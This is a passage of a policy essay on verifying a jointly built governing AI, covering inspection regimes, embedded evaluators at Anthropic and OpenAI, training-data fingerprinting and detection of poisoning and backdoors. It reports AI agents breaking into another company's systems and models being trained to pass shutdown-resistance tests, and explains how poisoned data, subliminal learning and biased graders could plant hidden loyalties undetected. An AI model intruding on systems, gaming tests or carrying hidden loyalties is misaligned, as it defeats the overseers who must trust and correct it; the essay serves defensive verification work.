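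A host's refusal to accept inspectors would be more damaging than it is in nuclear inspection, because fewer people can follow a large training run. Each member could nominate a pool of inspectors before the run starts, and the host could strike out a fixed number. After that, the host should be able to remove an inspector only for misconduct that the other members accept as proven. Keeping the same inspectors throughout would also avoid a problem Ehinger and Johnson report at the IAEA, where constant staff turnover made it hard to maintain continuity over a long project.

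### Counting chips and visiting developers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, three of which require site visits. At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identifying numbers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and read logs of what the chips had done. They could come periodically, stay permanently or arrive at short notice if a violation was suspected. At a chip factory, they could estimate the maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

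The visits to AI developers come closest to what a governing AI would need. Inspectors would review code, check that the company had tested its models as promised, and interview important staff about their concerns. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to cheat: a host might hide chips, falsify logs, conceal code or move the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. They recommend combining several methods so that one can cover another's weaknesses.

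In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. They write that many of the best technical solutions do not exist yet, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. For example, no chip can yet prove its location securely enough to convince a rival government, because a skilled attacker could extract its secret key and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors can instead count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. In its 2026 summary of their work, MIRI judges that states could introduce such inspections almost immediately.

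The members could also set something like a significant quantity for chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The members could therefore aim for a 90 per cent chance of discovering within a month that a host had diverted 1,000 chips. If the host had replaced them with dummies in a data centre of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine only 230 under the sampling rule, as long as they could recognise a dummy.

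The host might take a few chips from each of many data centres instead. Scher and Thiergart warn that centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. They should draw their sample from all the country's declared chips rather than from each site separately. They would also have to reduce the significant quantity as training became more efficient, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes much more slowly.

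Access is a weaker substitute when inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could repeat part of the declared work on machines both sides trust, or restrict the connections between groups of chips so that they can run models but not train large ones efficiently. The restriction would not help at the agreed training site, where the chips are supposed to be training a large model. Repeating the work could show that the host ran the program it declared, but not whether the program favours the host. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help inspectors find out, because an engineer may know why a colleague changed a grader.

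Neither proposal is designed to detect a hidden loyalty. Wasil and colleagues focus on detecting unauthorised training and data centres. Scher and Thiergart discuss testing a rival's model but regard the science of such tests as immature. MIRI's summary adds that in 2026 models were still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

### A significant quantity for capture

Nobody knows the smallest change to the data or graders that would capture a governing AI. The significant quantity for plutonium rests on physics, so it is the same in every country, whatever the owner intends. The effect of 1,000 forged documents or a biased grader, however, depends on the model, the rest of the data and when in the run they are used. Without a figure for *d*, inspectors cannot use the sampling rule to work out how many documents or rewards to check.

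The members could instead define the violation by its effect on the AI's decisions. Suppose they write a large set of disputes between A and B that both accept as evenly balanced, so that an impartial AI would favour each side half the time. They then decide that a shift of five percentage points towards the host is significant. With *n* independent cases, the standard deviation of the host's share of wins is about 0.5/√*n*. The calculation used for Rokkasho, with the same 95 per cent chance of detection and 5 per cent false-alarm rate, gives

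*n* = (3.29 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,080 cases

The testers would need about 27,000 cases to detect a shift of one point. Unlike the operators at Rokkasho, they can reduce their error as far as they like by adding cases, and an AI can judge thousands of disputes quickly.

This goal would cover only a general slant. A model with a backdoor could still decide all 27,000 cases fairly. The rivals would also have to agree on which disputes are evenly balanced, which might be almost as hard as settling them. The choice of five points is also political, since a much smaller slant could matter if the few cases it affected concerned nuclear weapons.

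For tampering that leaves no visible slant, the members could set goals for the process, such as a 90 per cent chance of discovering an unlogged change to the run within a day. Inspectors can count unlogged changes without knowing which are dangerous, and the members could treat even one as significant. Under the sampling rule, finding one altered item with 90 per cent probability means examining 90 per cent of all the items, so the members would need software to check every change automatically and inspectors to study only some in depth.

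Time limits for detection should be easier to set than size thresholds. Inspectors cannot delay a state's work on a weapon once it has diverted plutonium, but a captured model has no public authority until the members grant it. The members can take as long as they need to finish their checks, and the charter can forbid a handover until every required check is complete, even if a deadline passes. Theft of the weights is an exception because a thief could use them at once. Detection within a month would be far too slow, so inspectors would have to detect the theft while the weights were still being copied out of the facility.

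## Placing observers inside the training organisation

Embedded observers are at the training site every day, so they see more than inspectors who visit a few times a year. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders desks in their offices, and their agreements are the closest thing to a working example for a governing AI project.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model only at its final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports a further reason from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a safety group. If a model does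 well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, outsiders need the training data and logs to tell whether the company trained it to pass. A host could likewise train a governing AI on the same disputes that the other members planned to use to test its impartiality.

The company pilots are an easier case than a governing AI in one important way, because their observers mostly ask whether a model might work against its developer, which the developer also wants to know. A governing AI captured by its developer would serve that developer faithfully, and the developer would want to hide this.

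### The September pledges

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, Reuters reported.

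Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the one-page document does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company can set the terms itself and still keep the promise.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, drew criticism. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already had a partnership with it, announced in December 2025, that includes a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.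 Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But an evaluator in Accenture's position could lose much more than its fee if it embarrassed its client.

The companies also wanted more control than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

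### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and broadly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

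Other evaluators have less access to Anthropic than METR does. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. So far, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

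Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but the joint business group still gives it an interest in Anthropic's success.

METR published the first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement had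 suggested. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers must rely on METR's judgement about material they cannot see. Many people may be willing to do that, but a rival government probably would not unless its own staff had been present.

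### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the researchers used company devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

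On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

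Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning rewards and any available records of the model's reasoning, and it can query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach, since OpenAI could plausibly call almost any training record intellectual property.

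OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from them.

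METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on whether the two organisations agree on its scope.

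The agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement. In October, METR had published a plan for alignment assessments that would survey misalignment broadly and look for the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents.

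Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the main training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs.

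Transluce has editorial control of its report but must leave out all results on unreleased models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. Transluce will list in its public report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader review in early 2027.

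Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. A governing AI project would also benefit from such specialists, but it should count them as training staff, because people who help adjust a model should not also certify that nobody adjusted it improperly.

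### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Critics said these agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Thezvi objects that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what investigators examine.

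OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three called the November agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that nobody could tell him why they needed to after Altman's public commitment. Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, complained that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*.

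The assessors' accounts support much of what the dismissed researchers say, though the researchers may well have a grievance against OpenAI. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The dismissals could also make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord. That is consistent with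 the Accord, though its terms are vague.

By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive result on those terms. Apollo had not yet issued its reports, so it is too early to judge what the pilot will find.

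### Competitors testing each other from outside

OpenAI and Anthropic had already checked each other's models in the summer of 2025 without admitting anyone to their offices. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

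Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reports that the Claude models were good at prioritising instructions as their developer intended, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The Claude models often declined to answer when they might have been wrong, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more errors. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini about as well behaved as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and found most of the models tested prone to flattery.

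The companies did not need a good relationship to do this. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier the same month over a possible breach of the tools' terms of use. Testing a released model requires little trust, because the tester can see the answers and the developer reveals nothing about how it trained the model.

The exercise also included tests that the developer had not written. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful ways to test a model in difficult situations. Members of a governing AI project should likewise let each rival write its own tests and keep them secret until the AI has answered. But such tests cover only the finished model's behaviour. They could miss a loyalty with a rare trigger, and they would not show how the model acquired it. Embedded observers could look for the training examples or the grader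 that produced it.

### Scope and length of stay

Members of a governing AI project would have to negotiate many of the same terms as METR and Apollo. They should do so before the training run starts, while the host still needs their agreement. If they accept weak terms, the effects may be hard to see in a report that finds no problems.

A narrow scope is the easiest limitation to spot, if people read more than the headline. "We found no hidden loyalty in the reinforcement learning run" could be an honest statement about a model that had acquired a hidden loyalty from forged documents in pre-training. Officials who want to announce a success may shorten it to "We found no hidden loyalty".

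In the earlier invented example of 1,000 training runs, a clean report lowered the chance of capture from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Suppose that training has five stages, that tampering is equally likely in each, and that observers can examine only one. If the check does no better than chance on tampering in the other four, a clean report lowers the chance of capture only to about 1.6 per cent. If the host also knows which stage the observers will examine and tampers only with others, a clean report leaves it at 2 per cent.

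The agreement should cover everything that can affect the final weights, including work by contractors, and let the observers choose where to look first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around safety claims that the developer makes and evaluators try to verify or disprove. This gives a report a clear subject. For a governing AI, though, the other members should write the claims, because a host would avoid claiming anything it knew to be false.

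A short stay can also make a clean report misleading. An observer present for four months of a twelve-month run can truthfully report seeing no unlogged changes, even if the host made some in the other eight. Investigations tend to take longer than planned. METR and Redwood expected to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack and needed six. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Observers of a governing AI should be in place before the first data arrive and stay until the handover. If they cannot, their clean report should give the dates of their stay next to its conclusion.

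### Code, data and private interviews

Limits on observers' access to code and data may be hard to detect from a clean report. Observers might report that they reviewed 10,000 training examples and found nothing wrong, without mentioning that the host picked the examples. Readers should check who drew the sample. METR's right to sample checkpoints itself is a better precedent than Transluce's arrangement, in which OpenAI selects the tests and rules on each further request. Observers of a governing AI should be able to search all the data and code, draw their own samples and rerun parts of the training. They should also be able to read the staff's internal messages about the run, because an engineer who would not record an improper change in a log might mention it to a colleague.

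If the host approves every interviewee, it can leave out an engineer who has doubts, and the observers might then truthfully report that all the staff they interviewed had confirmed the official account. Observers need to speak to anyone in private, and the host should not learn who has told them what. They could draw names by lot each week and interview everyone chosen for an hour each, so that an interview would not mark anyone as an informant. Employees would also need protection. Reuters describes a public letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, in which evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

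The attestation rule in Apollo's agreement reasonably guards against employees' mistakes and gossip, but it would be dangerous in a governing AI project. Suppose an engineer tells an observer that a colleague has adjusted a grader to favour the host. If the host will not attest to this and the observer cannot find the adjustment, the public report can mention only that the host declined to confirm something. The other members should receive the full allegation, without the engineer's name, and treat it as unresolved until somebody has examined the grader.

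### Money and conflicts of interest

Observers who are short of money may run only cheap tests. They need chips and engineers to rerun training or put thousands of disputes to a model, and a host that pays for these can stop paying when it suits the host. A report that finds no problems should therefore list the tests that the observers wanted to run but could not afford. Donations pay for METR's work, although AI companies have also given it free access to their models. A governing AI project could require all members to pay into a fund for observers before training begins, with no right to withdraw the money.

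Conflicts of interest are harder to find because the report may look normal. An observer who hopes for a contract may soften the wording or postpone a question, and readers cannot see what the observer left out. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle if it wants the company to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

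OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods, and a governing AI project should have both. It should also appoint observers for the whole training run, so that their access never depends on the host renewing it. Two teams with different funders could examine the same records separately. If one cleared every batch of data and the other kept finding problems, the members would at least know to ask why.

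### Stating what could not be checked

The members should be least willing to give up the observers' right to state publicly what they could not check. Without it, a report based on a tenth of the evidence can look the same as a report based on all of it. The summer pilot at OpenAI lacked this protection, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. By November, METR could state that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Observers with this right can also reveal other weak terms by reporting that the host refused an interview or cut their visit short.

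However, disclosure does not replace the missing evidence. METR noted that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. A host could create the same difficulty deliberately by putting a biased grader inside a system it classified as secret. The charter should require observers to list every refusal under the claim it affects, and forbid them to issue a clean report on that claim until they have found another way to check it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which also ask for time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a host accused of capture could use it to destroy the evidence. The other members should therefore see findings when the host does.

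### Observers from a rival state

These terms are harder to agree when the observer works for a rival government. Anthropic can reasonably expect METR's staff not to pass its methods to a competitor. A Chinese engineer embedded in an American training run, or an American in a Chinese one, would go home to a government that wanted to know everything about it. Neither a contract nor a cool-off period would prevent that government from learning what the engineer saw. One well-placed engineer can do a lot of damage, as Khan did through his work for a Dutch subcontractor.

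Redactions offer little protection when the observer is a rival. Anthropic could show METR sensitive evidence and keep it out of the published report because it trusted METR. A host that did not trust its observers would have to withhold the evidence from them, so observers from a rival state would probably see less than METR did, even though they would need to see more.

The host could reduce this problem by having fewer secrets at the training site. The members could train the governing AI with methods that both rivals already know, since it does not have to be the most capable model in the world. The observers would then learn less that they could use at home, and the host would have less excuse to turn them away. The resulting AI would be less capable but easier for the members to check.

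Where some secrets remain, the members could divide the work between two groups of observers. The rival's own observers would examine the example answers, the graders and the log of changes, which matter most for loyalty and reveal relatively little about how to train a model efficiently. Observers from a third country that both sides accept would examine the code that makes the training fast. These third-country observers could miss something or come under pressure from the host, so the rival should be able to tell them what to look for and question them afterwards about their methods.

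The host could also spy on the observers. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the visiting researchers worked on company devices with company staff beside them, a sensible way to protect secrets if the company is honest. A host intent on capture could use the same arrangement to read the observers' planned tests, then train the AI to pass them. The observers would need a room that the host could not enter, with computers chosen by the random selection method that MacArthur and colleagues proposed for arms control. Guards could search people at the door to stop them from taking out weights and code.

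Employees would also be taking a bigger risk. OpenAI's researchers lost their jobs, but an engineer who told a foreign official about a suspicious grader might go to prison for espionage. Before training started, the host would have to make it legal for its citizens to discuss the run with accredited observers. Many engineers would still keep quiet, so the members should not take their silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

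Some observers would probably be spies, and the host would sometimes be right to expel one. The host could also falsely accuse an observer of spying in order to expel them just before tampering with the training run. The charter could take away the advantage of doing this by requiring training to pause whenever an observer left, for whatever reason, until a replacement from the approved pool had arrived and checked what had changed.

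## Checking the training data

Observers who arrive before the training run starts can begin by checking the data. If they report that the data are sound, they could mean any of three things. The first is that nobody has changed the agreed set, and observers can be almost certain of this. The second is that the AI was trained only on that set, and they can be fairly confident of this. The third is that nothing in the set would make the AI favour one member, which no method can yet show.

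### Agreeing on the set and freezing it

The members first agree on sources, such as web pages, books, computer code and archives that each member contributes. They should prefer web pages collected before the project was announced, because afterwards anyone could post text hoping the AI would learn from it. They also agree on filters, the programs that remove duplicates, spam and poor writing. A filter for poor writing could remove most of one country's newspapers, so the members should each read the filters' code, run it on the same raw text and confirm that they all get the same result.

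The members then freeze the set and record its fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula always produces 256 binary digits, whatever the file's size, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. A member can therefore write down the string and use it years later to check a copy of the whole set.

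If the members made only one fingerprint of the whole dataset, they would have to process all of it again to check a single document. They can instead fingerprint each document, combine the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until one is left. A billion documents take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The host can then prove that a document belongs to the set by showing it with 30 other fingerprints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests this structure for developers who want to reveal only part of their data.

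Each member should compute the final fingerprint on its own equipment before training begins. Members can then search the frozen set and read samples from it. If the members agree to remove something, they freeze the set again and record a new fingerprint. Confidential archives could stay in a jointly run data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose, where members could search them without taking copies.

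A fingerprint proves only that the training set has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint. If a member forged its diplomatic memoranda before the freeze, the fingerprint will match the forgeries.

### Confirming that the machines read it

A host could freeze one set and train on another. To rule this out, observers need evidence from the run itself.

A device that monitors what enters the machines is one source of evidence. *If you can't trust then verify* describes one that reads every prompt and response in a data centre but sends out only their fingerprints. The data centre's operator recalculates the fingerprints before passing on each of the device's messages, which shows that the device is not leaking secrets. The proposal concerns models in use, but the members could place a similar device between the stored data and the training chips, then compare its fingerprints with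 those of the frozen set. The device would miss any data that reached the chips by another route.

The checkpoints can provide evidence too, because a model remembers best what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this with the same penalty that drives pre-training:

memorisation = average penalty on documents kept out of training − penalty on this document

If the average penalty is 3.1 and the penalty on a particular document is 2.9, that document's memorisation score is 0.2. The score typically jumps at the first checkpoint after the model is trained on the document, then fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (weights), and in other models with up to a billion. Their tests need only 1 per cent of the documents and add about 1.3 per cent to the computation the run requires.

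They also use the fingerprint to choose the model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the documents. Changing one document would change the whole order. A host that had trained on a forbidden set therefore could not easily find an innocent set that would explain the same checkpoints.

These tests are good at showing that the model was trained on the declared documents, but much weaker at showing that it was trained on nothing else, because observers cannot test the model's memory of a document they have never seen. Choi and colleagues detected added text of a different kind by repeating the affected part of the training, even when they had added only 5 per cent. But they acknowledge that a modest addition to a few parts of the run could escape detection, and that their method cannot yet find planted backdoors.

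If observers suspect that the host used a particular collection, they can test the model for signs of it. A method in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) detected an average of 95.2 per cent of the collections that models had trained on, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Three older methods averaged between 56 and 73 per cent. The tests covered 11 openly available models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Such a test could confirm a tip from an engineer, but observers would need a copy of the suspected collection.

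A mathematical proof would be better than statistical evidence. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* offers a way to prove that each training step used the data the trainer had committed to, without showing that data to an auditor. So far it works only for linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. Repeating parts of the run in a trusted data centre is more practical, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to verify almost every property of the training, including the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that researchers have done few experimental tests of such methods.

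Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates much of its training material during the run, so that material can't be frozen beforehand. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrive in large batches if the host fingerprints each batch before using it, but it does not cover reinforcement learning. Observers would have to record the model's attempts as they happened and rely more on checking the graders that score them.

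### Reading a sample

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hidden loyalty is more complicated and might take more documents. But the members should not assume that clean data will dilute poisoned data, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples during fine-tuning can strengthen a planted behaviour.

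Suppose that a set of a billion documents contains 250 bad ones, and observers want a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The IAEA's sampling rule gives

10⁹ × (1 − 0.05^(1/250)) ≈ 12 million documents

Reading them at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. A project with a trillion-dollar budget could easily afford to hire the hundred people needed to finish in a year.

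This assumes that readers would recognise a bad document when they read it. The sample would contain about three bad documents on average, and a competent forger would make them look like the rest. If readers recognised only one bad document in ten, they would need to read about 119 million documents, which would take 1,000 working years. If they recognised none, reading the entire set would not help.

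### Searching and using AI readers

Observers can search the data much faster when they know what to look for. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a system that took 50 days on one machine to index 46 terabytes of internet text for exact searches, and estimates that 75 machines would take 19 hours. The system in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) can also find passages with similar wording, and took about 54 hours to index 1.4 trillion tokens.

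A member worried about its claim to a strait could retrieve every training document that mentions the strait. If there were 40,000, its historians could read them in about 670 hours at a minute each. They could also compare the other side's record of a meeting with their own government's, which might reveal a forgery that looked genuine by itself. If they confirmed a forgery, they could search the rest of the data for phrases from it.

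Observers can also work backwards from a model's output to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. If a checkpoint gave a strange answer about the strait, observers could look for its source. But they would first have to see the answer, and a backdoor could hide it from them.

AI systems can check the training data without a search term. Choi and colleagues assume that running a model costs about a third as much as training it on the same text. On that assumption, a model as large as the new one could read all the data once for about a third of the cost of pre-training, and a model a tenth of the size could do so for about 3 per cent of that cost. The members could therefore afford to have several AI systems read every document.

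Even a small false-alarm rate would leave people with a lot to read. In a set of a billion documents, a reader that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would leave people 10 million to check, nearly as many as the random sample above. At one false alarm per thousand, they would have a million to check, which would take about eight working years. That is manageable if the reader also catches most of the bad documents.

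Current evidence suggests that inspecting the training data might not reveal harmful documents planted in it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on eight harmful fine-tuning sets, whose examples looked innocent one at a time, and five harmless sets. When the auditor could only inspect the data, it caught 23.1 per cent of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When it could also run tests and question the model before and after fine-tuning, it caught 56.2 per cent. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models would probably do better, though the people planting documents could use them too. The sets were also much smaller than a pre-training set.

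The results support examining the model as well as its data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity in ways that can reveal the subject. Members could look for such traces after each round of fine-tuning, though a few bad documents scattered through pre-training might leave much fainter ones.

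An AI used to read the training data might itself be loyal to the rival that supplied it, so each rival should use its own AI to read the whole dataset. People from both sides should examine whatever either AI flags.

### Text that AI models generate

AI models that write example answers for a governing AI can pass on their traits, even through text that seems unrelated to those traits. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes its first demonstration, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then used the remaining lists to train a "student" that had started as the same model. The student often began to name owls as its favourite animal, although a person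 reading its training data would have seen only numbers.

Researchers disagree about how easily this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues reported that the effect depended on training a small add-on, called an adapter, while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when they tested the student with different standing instructions from those used in training. They concluded that it was a fragile way to transmit a trait.

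Feng and colleagues then showed that the amount of data matters. When they trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, it named cats as its favourite 3 per cent of the time if they trained all its weights, and 87 per cent if they trained only the smallest adapter. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly to the student even when they trained all its weights. A governing AI might learn from far more generated text than that, so its builders should not rely on the effect being fragile. However, most of the research concerns simple preferences, and it is less clear whether a bias towards one government would spread in the same way.

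Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student started as the same model, so the members could have an unrelated model write the examples. This is sensible but may not be enough. In experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests, and researchers remove every answer that refers to the country. The preference can still pass to students from other families of models. Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and that people and AI judges could often identify them.

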